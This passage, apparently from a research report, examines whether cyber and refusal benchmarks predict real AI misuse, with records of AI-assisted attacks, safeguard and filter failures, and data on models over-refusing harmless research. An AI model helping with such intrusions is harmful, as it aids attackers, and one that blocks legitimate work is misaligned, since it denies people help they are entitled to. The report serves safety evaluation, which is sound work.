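Both models do worse on the range than their short-task scores suggest. AISI says the results on its other ranges are broadly consistent, but it treats this evidence as weaker because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to carry out the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. If the problem is planning, attackers could partly make up for it by dividing the work into shorter pieces, and the short-task score might then be the better guide.

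Short tasks are also becoming less useful for ranking the leading models as scores near the maximum. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with a tight token limit.

Neither kind of score includes price. A full-length range attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one Opus attempt. The extra attempts could outweigh a large difference in skill against an undefended network, but the first few failures might alert a defended one.

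### Records of AI-assisted attacks

Most public records of AI-assisted attacks come from AI developers and security firms. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses accounts that Anthropic banned and describes an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was published in May. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* summarises a further report that Google published in November. The table covers five of the cases, and its last column is a judgement about whether the benchmarks of the time tested the skills involved.

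| Case | What the record documents | Who stands behind it | Would earlier scores have predicted it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | An agent built on Claude chained together many stages of attacks on governments and critical infrastructure in several countries | Anthropic | Partly. Tests covered the separate skills but rarely the coordination |
| Criminals' exploit, May 2026 | A script that attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker, possibly stopped before use | Google, which worked with the maker on the flaw but inferred the use of AI from the style of the code | Only in general, because nobody has identified the model |
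| Russian-speaking espionage group, September 2026 | AI-run workflows aimed at more than 20 organisations, with mail stolen from at least eight | Anthropic; Microsoft had separately described one of the methods | Mostly not. Deceiving people and rebuilding detected malware fall outside most tests |
| French-speaking activist, September 2026 | One person who broke into at least four websites and stole about 140,000 records from a political platform | Anthropic | Partly. Tests cover attacks on websites but not the use of stolen access to AI models |
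| Automated attack software, November 2026 | A system that studies software updates, writes attacks on the flaws they fix and runs them without a human in those stages | Google, from an exposed server | Yes, in kind. Tasks from real software flaws are very similar |

There is little outside verification of Anthropic's reports. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) attributes its account of the September cases to the company. Microsoft's report supports the existence of one operation but not Anthropic's description of what Claude did in it. Anthropic is best placed to know what Claude did because it holds the conversations, but it also has an interest in appearing vigilant. Outside the AI developers, the security company ESET found that state-linked groups mainly used AI to speed up laborious tasks between April and September 2026, according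 to ERTNews' *Изкуственият интелект отваря нови възможности за кибератаки, предупреждават експерти* (2026).

As benchmark scores rose, recorded attacks became more automated, as a forecaster using the scores would have expected. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks predict attacks, because almost any measure of AI progress rose over the same period. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns against treating capability measures as estimates of how likely real incidents are.

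The forecaster would probably have predicted the details less well. Google's chief threat analyst told Hindustan Times that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale, although progress on the hardest tasks might have suggested that they would soon rely on newly discovered flaws. Many of the intrusions in Anthropic's report began with stolen passwords or access keys. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) finds that benchmarks still don't cover the full course of an attack, so a score may miss the stages at which a model helps most.

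Data from banned accounts suggest such a mismatch. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts from March 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network, which is much of what The Last Ones tests. The range therefore measures an uncommon but serious use of models. Accounts in that 6.5% averaged a risk score of 56.4 out of 100 on Anthropic's own scale, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

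Reliability on a fixed task is also a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve by trying many targets. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. That sounds too limited for an espionage campaign. But an attacker can supply ready-made tools, divide up the work and move on when a target proves difficult. If an agent had only a 2% chance against each of 50 independent targets, the chance of at least one success would be

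1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

One of the groups in Anthropic's report targeted roughly fifty organisations.

### Why incident counts can't validate a score

A low incident count doesn't show that a model with high benchmark scores is low risk. Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on Fable or Mythos, which are more capable. The company points to Mythos's safeguards, but it also restricted access to Mythos, and Fable had been available for only part of the period. The count doesn't show which of these factors explains why no malicious activity was found.

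The number of recorded incidents for a model is roughly

recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share detected and attributed

A benchmark might predict the success rate of attacks, but differences in the number of attempts and in the share of successes traced to the right model can easily hide this in incident records. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts with an older model, of which 2% succeed, and 100 with a newer one, of which 6% succeed. If investigators trace half of the successes to the right model, they will record 10 incidents for the older model and 3 for the newer one, even though an attempt with the newer model is three times as likely to succeed.

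The number of attempts to misuse a model depends on its popularity, price and release date, and on whether attackers can get access to it. Safeguards affect both the number of attempts and the success rate. A popular coding tool will probably appear in many incidents simply because attackers, like other programmers, find it convenient. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts they studied had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

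Detection also changes over time. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Neither their accounts nor Anthropic's September cases are a random sample of misuse. The study included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable.

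Attribution can fail even when investigators notice the attack. Some attackers used Claude with keys stolen from its customers, which made the activity look like the customers' own. Attackers can also download a model and run it on their own machines, where no developer sees what they do, so the models with the fewest safeguards may have the most incomplete records. Counting all "AI-assisted" attacks won't solve the problem. Google's chief threat analyst says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every attacker probably uses AI in some way. If so, the count is close to the total number of attacks, and we can learn little from it about what AI added.

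Saebo and colleagues note that models under test also reached real systems in 2026. Those incidents should be counted separately because they began with an evaluation rather than an attacker.

### A fair test of prediction

A fair test would start before a model's release. The evaluator would publish its scores together with a specific prediction, such as: "Over the next six months, attackers who try to break into networks with this model will succeed at least one and a half times as often as those who use its predecessor." The prediction would define an attempt and a success, and state what safeguards and access limits it assumes. Otherwise the evaluator could explain away any result afterwards. (Expert judgement could turn puzzle scores into such predictions, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) already uses these scores to inform risk thresholds.)

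Developers would then report outcomes per unit of exposure. Total use of the model is the simplest measure of exposure, but it mixes attackers with everyone else. The number of identified intrusion attempts would be better, because the result would depend less on the model's popularity. Outside investigators who don't know the benchmark scores should decide which attempts succeeded, using evidence from victims as well as the developer's logs. They should also estimate how many cases they missed, for example by checking how many of the attacks that victims or security firms discovered independently also appear in the developer's records.

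The test needs more cases than a typical threat report describes. If two models have equal exposure and one produces R times as many successful attacks as the other, the number of cases needed for the model with fewer is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × (1 + R) / (R − 1)²

for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. For R = 1.5, that means about 80 cases for one model and 120 for the other. For R = 3, about 8 and 24 would be enough. A few detailed case studies could therefore support only a very large difference. A developer with hundreds of banned accounts might have enough data for a smaller one if it broke the figures down by model and recorded which attempts succeeded.

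Predictions based on benchmark scores should also be more accurate than a simple forecast, such as one that assumes the success rate will keep rising as it did over the previous year. Benchmark scores can rise along with the number of attacks without improving on that forecast.

AISI reports that the jump in capability in April 2026 prompted international warnings. If defenders respond by fixing their systems, fewer attacks will succeed, and a correct prediction based on the benchmark will seem to have exaggerated the danger. Predictions should therefore also specify the level of defence, for example by stating whether they apply to organisations that have installed current security updates.

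Authorised attacks on real systems would avoid several of these problems. Companies already pay specialists to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. If they let agents with different benchmark scores try the same networks, with defenders working normally, researchers would know about every attempt, whether it failed and which model made it. AISI plans to track how AI-assisted tests of this kind perform on real systems. The results could show whether a model with a higher range score gets further into a defended network, but not how many criminals will attempt attacks or which targets they will choose.

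## Whether refusal benchmarks predict harmful help in deployment

To give an attacker much help, a model must both comply with dangerous requests and be capable enough to answer them correctly. Neither a refusal rate nor a capability score can therefore predict harmful help alone.

Suppose two models each receive 1,000 dangerous requests. The first refuses 95% of them, and 90% of the answers it gives are usable. The second refuses half, but only 4% of its answers are usable. The first model gives 45 usable answers and the second gives 20, although a refusal benchmark would rank the first as much safer.

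Multiplying an average refusal score by an average capability score doesn't fully solve this. For each request, let w be the chance that the model answers and q the chance that its answer would be usable. The share of requests that end in a usable answer is then

H = w̄ × q̄ + Cov(w, q)

where w̄ and q̄ are averages over all the requests. The covariance is positive if the model tends to answer the requests it is good at, and negative if it tends to refuse them. Take a model that answers half of all dangerous requests and has the skill to get half of them right. If skill and willingness are unrelated, H is 25%. If the model answers exactly the requests it can get right, H is 50%, and if it refuses exactly those, H is zero. Evaluators therefore need to measure both on the same requests, which is awkward when a developer tests skill on a version of the model without safeguards and refusals on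 the released version.

### How evaluators score a refusal

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from SecureBio, tested 52 models on 398 questions they should refuse and 144 they should answer, asking each model every question ten times. If the provider's filter blocks a question, that counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three AI models vote on whether the response contains the specific information requested. A response that gives this information with a warning still counts as an answer, while one that gives only general information counts as a refusal.

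This procedure records whether the model gave the information but not whether the information was correct. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the share of questions answered as an upper bound on access to information, not as a measure of uplift. Refusal rates can also vary widely by topic. Four Claude models refused 94% to 96% of the dangerous questions, but a single topic accounted for 42% to 45% of those they answered, so an attacker who needed that topic would have been refused far less often than average.

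Many responses are neither clear refusals nor clear answers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses into five categories, including partial help with caveats. On the benchmark's riskier "dual-use" requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave full help on 16.2% and partial help on 64.3%. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of these requests and gave partial help on at least 10%. A yes-or-no score has to count all that partial help as either refusal or help. Refusal rates also depend on how refusal is defined. The paper's methods count direct refusals and unusable responses, while its results count direct and indirect refusals, so GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use requests is 31.0% by the first definition and 42.1% by the second.

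Openly malicious wording makes refusal too easy. HarmBench is a general refusal test with 400 harmful requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *helm harmbench* lists results for 81 models that received these requests directly, and marks the test as saturated. The original HarmBench also tests models under attack and uses a different grader, so a high score on the direct version is weak evidence about the harder one. Someone who wants help with a crime has an obvious reason not to announce it. (AgentHarm's correlation with another compliance test doesn't settle this, because both use forbidden requests.)

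Most of these tests also stop after one message. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, point out that harmful use of an AI agent would probably involve many exchanges, along with results from the laboratory. A refusal rate per message could therefore be misleading. If a model refuses a user 19 times and answers once, its refusal rate is 95%, but that one answer may have been all the user needed.

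### Which requests a model should refuse

RefusalBench contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ only in the target protein. The harmless version uses a human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls. This design isolates the effect of the target well, but it doesn't establish that the dual-use request is harmful.

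RefusalBench includes a dual-use request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein could be useful in an antidote or a detector, but RefusalBench counts a refusal as correct. BioSecBench-Refusal includes a very similar request, for proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, but classes it as routine research because it resembles work on antivenoms, and counts a refusal as hindering science. The same model could therefore seem appropriately cautious on one benchmark and too restrictive on the other.

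Weidener and colleagues partly address this with 15 further requests that explicitly aim at harm and have no defensive or medical purpose. They measure how well a model separates risky requests from harmless ones with Youden's J:

J = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

J is 1 for a model that refuses every risky request and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate. The table gives results for seven of the 19 models, ordered by overall refusal rate on the main benchmark.

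| Model | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused | J, dual-use | J, openly harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
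| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate of all 19 models but barely distinguishes risky requests from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate but first by J. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had answered, and 21 of those were harmless. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so Opus 4.7 blocked more research without any measured gain in safety.

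The choice of risky requests matters as much as the choice of measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of the dual-use requests but 96% of the openly harmful ones, while GPT-5.4 Mini refused a smaller share of the openly harmful ones. The scoring may explain part of GPT-5.4 Mini's odd result, because the program that graded responses to the openly harmful requests searches for refusal phrases and can miss a hedged refusal.

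J measures calibration well but danger poorly, because it penalizes refusing a harmless request as much as answering a risky one. Grok beats Claude Opus 4.6 on J because it rarely refuses harmless requests, but it gave full or partial help on 18% of the dual-use requests, while Opus 4.6 gave none. That 18% is more relevant than J for predicting harmful help, provided the requests are dangerous and the answers are good, but RefusalBench doesn't establish either condition. Its finding that refusal rates misrank models is convincing for calibration, but it isn't evidence that Grok would help fewer attackers.

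### One model, several refusal rates

Two biology benchmarks gave very different refusal rates for Kimi K2.6, which would be surprising if refusal were a stable trait of the model. Kimi refused 95% of RefusalBench's dual-use requests and 92% of the harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues found that it refused fewer than 30% of their dangerous questions and answered about 98% or more of their harmless ones. The subject may explain some of this difference, since RefusalBench covers only protein design. Weidener and colleagues also reached Kimi through an intermediary service, which could have added a filter. Whatever the cause, neither result would have predicted the other, so it is hard to see how either could predict what Kimi does for a real user without more detail about how that user reaches it.

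Refusal rates also change after release. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models in July 2026, within weeks of the first test, using the same questions and grading.

| Model | Dangerous questions refused, first test | Refused, July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

None of Gemini's refusals in the first test came from a filter outside the model, but by July nearly all of them did. Google had evidently changed the safeguards around the model without changing its name. The instructions that an app's developer puts before a user's request can affect refusals even more. Weidener and colleagues ran a small test of 36 requests under four sets of general instructions. The refusal rates of two Claude models varied by at most 7 percentage points across the four sets, while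 those of three models from other companies varied by 27 to 87. A refusal score therefore applies to a particular model, with particular filters and instructions, on a particular date.

### Filters and judgement

BioSecBench-Refusal tests agents that can open data files and use tools. It has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that contain a hazard but don't name it, so the agent has to spot it. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and agent software. These refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

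Most refusals came from filters that acted before the model had examined the task. GPT-5.5's provider blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined only another 4%. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), which Wintermute and colleagues take as a sign that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. That is plausible, but the correlation would also be high if some companies were stricter than others, and the 16 combinations involve only four companies.

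The experts' wording also partly explains the higher refusal rate on routine tasks. These tasks often contain words such as "pathogen", while the experts avoided obvious warning signs in the hazardous ones. The result is good evidence that filters can miss a hazard that the request doesn't name, but it doesn't show how often real users make such requests. The benchmark counts any attempt at an answer as acceptance, even if the answer is useless. The team also has a stake in the debate. LatchBio, one of the companies involved, complains in its post *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that current refusals disrupt legitimate work.

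Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, separates the effects of different safeguards. ("Uplift" here means a change in benchmark results, not in what people can do.) A request first goes to the model's provider, which may refuse it. If the provider allows it, an additional filter examines the draft answer and can allow it, add a warning, remove part of it or refuse. Let S be the share of risky requests on which either safeguard intervenes, minus the share of harmless ones. Because the additional filter only acts on requests that the provider allowed, S divides exactly into two parts:

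S = S from the provider + S from the additional filter

Mahato tried three additional filters with each of two models. Two of the six combinations, both with Claude Opus 4.5, met the criteria set in advance, with S values of 51.1 and 55.3 percentage points. The provider's own refusals already gave 55.3 points, so one filter made the result about 4 points worse and the other changed nothing. An evaluator who saw only the final scores might have credited both filters with what the provider's refusals had achieved.

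These two combinations obstructed harmless work much more on some tests than on others. They intervened on 3.7% and 0% of a set of LAB-Bench questions, but on 48.9% and 44.7% of RefusalBench's harmless requests. On 104 new pairs of harmless and risky requests, they intervened on 40.4% and 29.8% of the harmless ones, both above Mahato's limit of 20%. A developer that reported only the LAB-Bench figures could claim that its safeguards barely hinder scientists' work.

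### Grading the help as well as the refusal

DualChem, which Scale AI developed with a US government centre for AI standards, measures both whether models answer and how accurate their answers are. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the benchmark has 600 chemistry questions with ambiguous uses, and that Scale tested roughly 30 models on it. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use.

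Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when they judged the risk high and the benefit low, but "we actually don't see this dependency." If so, a model's overall refusal rate on chemistry questions poorly predicts how it responds to the most dangerous ones. RefusalBench reports a somewhat different pattern in biology, where the average refusal rate rose from 20.0% on harmless requests to 33.6% on borderline requests and 41.8% on dual-use ones. The two results may be compatible, because RefusalBench ranks risk by the official status of the target, while DualChem compares refusals with the models' own judgements. Sehwag also describes DualChem as a study of how much uplift a novice could get, but model accuracy alone can't show that.

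Scale AI's *Fortress* describes an earlier benchmark, FORTRESS, which grades how much harmful content an answer contains. The benchmark covers weapons, political violence and crime. Experts wrote 500 public harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless one on a similar topic, such as a request for the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it. Each harmful prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer. Three AI judges vote on these questions, and the share of "yes" verdicts is the answer's risk score. A separate score is the percentage of harmless prompts the model refuses.

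Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 13 but refused 21% of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek R1 refused only 0.5% of them and had a risk score of 74. However, models that refused more harmless prompts didn't always have lower risk scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 13% and had a risk score of 30, so it did worse on both measures than Claude 4 Opus in its "thinking" mode, which refused 2% and scored 25.

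The risk score measures both whether a model answers and what the answer contains, while a refusal rate measures only the first. But averaging the scores loses some of that information. A model scores 25 if it gives the attacker a quarter of what they want on every request, or if it fully answers a quarter of requests and refuses the rest. The second kind of model is probably more dangerous, because its answers are complete.

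FORTRESS also depends on AI judges, which can be unreliable. Mahato edited answers to add or remove material and asked three models to judge how the content had changed. When the models scored several criteria at once, they got the direction of the change right only 36% to 59% of the time, well below the required 90%. In a later experiment, asking about one criterion at a time raised accuracy by about 8 points, which mildly supports using narrow questions like those in FORTRESS.

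### What deployment data could check

A developer could test a refusal benchmark against its own traffic. It would draw a random sample of real conversations, have reviewers pick out the requests for dangerous help, and record how often the model refused. Specialists would grade the model's answers to the rest. The benchmark has predictive validity if its scores match these results on each topic, for the same model with the same filters in the same month.

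Because dangerous requests are rare, reviewers have to read many conversations to find them. Reading only the conversations that an automated classifier has flagged would be quicker, but it would miss the requests the classifier doesn't recognise, which are the ones its filter is most likely to let through. The developer therefore has to sample unflagged conversations too. If reviewers read 10,000 of them and find no harmful help, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% interval), which would mean 30,000 cases among 100 million conversations.

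Users also change what they ask in response to safeguards, which makes the refusal rate in real traffic hard to interpret. Suppose a model receives 900 obviously dangerous requests and refuses them all, and receives 100 subtle ones and refuses 20. Its refusal rate is 92%. If users then send only 100 obvious requests, the rate falls to 60%, but the model still answers 80 dangerous requests. The developer should therefore count usable answers as well as refusals, and ideally follow each user's whole attempt instead of single messages.

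User reports are another possible check. The novices in the computer study reported few obstacles from safeguards, but they were doing assigned tasks, and someone with a harmful purpose might ask for different things.

Published misuse cases can reveal a kind of request that a benchmark leaves out. An evaluator could write test questions based on them and see whether models refuse these as often as they refuse the existing ones. But as with the cyber cases, developers choose which cases to publish, so the published cases can't show how common harmful help is.

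Account bans don't measure harmful help either, because a ban shows that the developer noticed a user, not that the model helped. A user may be banned after a first request trips a filter, before learning anything, while another gets useful answers to ordinary-looking questions and keeps their account. To make bans informative, the developer would have to report how many dangerous requests each banned user made, how many the model answered and how good the answers were. Even then, its records wouldn't show whether a user it turned away got the same help from a more permissive model.

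## What evidence would connect a score to a level of risk

Medicine has long used surrogate endpoints, which are measures that stand in for the outcome that matters. For example, a trial of a cancer drug may measure whether tumours shrink, because waiting to see whether patients live longer would take years. Doctors have worked out what evidence is needed to connect a surrogate to the outcome, partly because patients once died after doctors relied on an untested one.

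### What medicine requires of a surrogate

After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It compared drug and placebo only in patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs already worked on the surrogate measure. In the final count for two of the drugs, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died after an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

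Irregular beats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs made death more likely. A benchmark could fail in the same way. Models with higher WMDP scores might generally be more dangerous, but lowering one model's score by unlearning might not make it any safer. A correlation across ordinary models wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of them got their scores through unlearning.

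*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's results from heart attack patients to people with quite different heart conditions. A benchmark that predicts uplift for novices may likewise be a poor guide to uplift for experts.

Agencies that decide whether to pay for treatments now distinguish three levels of evidence for a surrogate. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes these levels, and the last column of the table applies them to benchmarks.

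| Level of evidence | In medicine | For a safety benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausibility | The surrogate lies on the path from disease to outcome | The questions concern a step that an attacker has to complete |
| Individual | Patients who do better on the surrogate live longer | Participants who get better answers from a model succeed more often |
| Trial | Treatments that improve the surrogate more also extend life more | Models with higher scores give people larger gains |

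Trial-level evidence matters most, and CAST patients were treated without it. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls for evidence at both the individual and the trial level. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that a single trial can't supply trial-level evidence, so researchers have to combine several.

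*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) explains how researchers test whether a surrogate predicts survival. They plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on survival on the other. They then fit a line and calculate R², the share of the variation in survival effects that the surrogate explains. Germany's IQWiG, which assesses treatments, accepts a surrogate as valid if the 95% interval for the correlation lies entirely at or above 0.85, and rejects it if the interval lies entirely at or below 0.7. These cutoffs are arbitrary, as Kemp and Prasad say, but some surrogates predict survival effects very well. Across 15 colon cancer trials, the effect on survival without a relapse explained 90% of the variation in the effect on overall survival.

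A review of 65 pairings of a cancer surrogate with survival found a high correlation in only 15. Between 2009 and 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration approved cancer drugs for 55 uses because of their effect on a surrogate. For 36 of these, nobody had done a trial-level validation, which tests across trials whether effects on the surrogate predict effects on survival. Nobody has done the equivalent validation for biology benchmarks either.

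### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio took the phrase "correlates of uplift" from vaccine research, where "correlates of protection" are easily measured immune responses that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine will work. SecureBio suggests starting from the transcripts of an uplift trial. If one model helped participants avoid a common mistake and another did not, researchers can check whether the two models score differently on a benchmark task that tests the same technique, and whether the difference in scores matches the difference in how much the models helped.

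The reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts began this work by identifying mistakes that newer models no longer make. Comparing differences requires trials of more than one model, and hardly any are available. Vaccaro and colleagues list three uplift ratios from Anthropic's trials on planning the reconstruction of a virus: 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) pairs the last two with VCT scores of about 35% and 38%. The higher score goes with the higher uplift, but two points are too few to establish a relationship.

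Adding figures from other studies would make the results less consistent. Opus 4 had an uplift of 2.5 in a trial that asked people to plan how to acquire a weapon, well above its 1.82 on the virus task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on acquisition plans, Vaccaro and colleagues list 2.1 from that model's system card and 1.5 from the next system card. If both figures describe the same model, they differ by more than the results for 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 did on the virus task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study.

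A study from Amazon shows how a plausible surrogate can mislead. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked people with a little relevant training to write hypothetical attack plans, some with a model and some with only public tools. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, expert-level instructions appeared across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for the radiological ones. Anyone who had used the quality of the instructions as a surrogate would have expected uplift in all four. (The study may have missed smaller gains in the other three, and a grade for a written plan is itself a surrogate.)

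### How many trials, and how large

Suppose researchers do collect several trials and find a correlation of 0.8 between a model's score and the uplift it gives. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n trials. A correlation of 0.8 gives z ≈ 1.10. With five trials the 95% interval for z is 1.10 ± 1.39, and converting the ends back gives the first row of the table.

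| Trials, each with a different model | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.8 |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

Five trials are too few to establish that higher scores go with more uplift. Twenty are enough for that, but not to tell whether the relationship is moderate or strong. Meeting IQWiG's threshold with 15 trials would require an observed correlation of about 0.95, roughly the correlation found in the colon cancer trials.

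Small trials make this harder because chance moves each measured uplift away from its true value. If half the variation in measured uplift between trials is noise, even a perfect benchmark would have an expected correlation with measured uplift of only about 0.71 (√0.5). A good surrogate might then fail IQWiG's standard.

So the trials also have to be large. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. Detecting a doubling to 13.2%, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, takes

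n ≈ 7.85 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 317

people per group, about four times as many as that trial had. Because the two kinds of error have such unequal costs, Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power, which changes the 7.85 to 13.0.

| Completion rate with a model | Uplift ratio | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 1.5 | 1,090 | 1,800 |
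| 13.2% | 2 | 317 | 526 |
| 19.8% | 3 | 99 | 164 |
| 33% | 5 | 32 | 53 |

(The last row is a rough estimate because the formula works poorly when only a few people succeed.) Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting, and a trial the size of Active Site's can detect that. The choice of threshold is a judgement about risk, and a developer who wants to detect a twofold uplift needs ten times as many people.

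Vaccaro and colleagues also propose a regression that predicts uplift from several benchmarks at once:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here each BM is a benchmark score and each β is its weight, estimated from past trials. A developer could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores and run a human trial only if the estimate passed a threshold. This is the most practical use proposed for correlates of uplift, but it needs many more trials than benchmarks. With five trials and five benchmarks, the regression will normally fit the past trials perfectly even if none of the benchmarks is related to uplift.

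### Asking experts to fill the gap

Without enough trials, some researchers ask experts to supply the connection. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this with Cybench. They imagined a criminal group attacking a large company and concentrated on one step, the successful development and deployment of malware. The procedure was as follows:

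1. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at this step, without a language model, at 25%.
2. The researchers chose five Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5½ hours.
3. For each task, cybersecurity experts assumed that it was the hardest one a model could solve, and estimated the group's chance of success with that model.
4. The experts saw one another's estimates, discussed them for five minutes and gave a final figure.
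5. The researchers averaged the final figures and fitted a curve through them.

Two experts left halfway, and the researchers excluded two others who misunderstood the question, so only five gave usable answers throughout. They worked in two separate groups. The table shows the range of final estimates for the first four tasks.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
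| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

By the fourth task, group A thought the model would more than double the criminals' chance of success, and group B thought it would raise that chance by a third. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that puzzles are isolated problems while real malware development is messy, and that few people know how to use a model well. The same disagreement runs through the whole debate about surrogates, and the benchmark didn't settle it. Murray and colleagues rightly conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't help and that uplift studies would.

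The agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks. One member of group A went from 40% to 55% on the fourth task after seeing colleagues' first estimates of 55% and 60%. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimates with each task simply because the tasks were in order of difficulty. The study's summary estimates are a 30–35% chance of success with early-2025 models and 40–65% with a model that solves all of Cybench. Every model that solves the whole benchmark gets the same estimate.

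### Chaining the estimates

In December 2025, the same research organisation, SaferAI, published a much larger model of this kind. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each one they estimate

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

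and they break the chance of success into the steps of an attack:

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here sᵢ means that step i succeeds, and B is the hardest task the AI model can solve on Cybench or BountyBench, depending on the step. Experts give a best guess and a plausible range for each quantity. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of annual damage in dollars.

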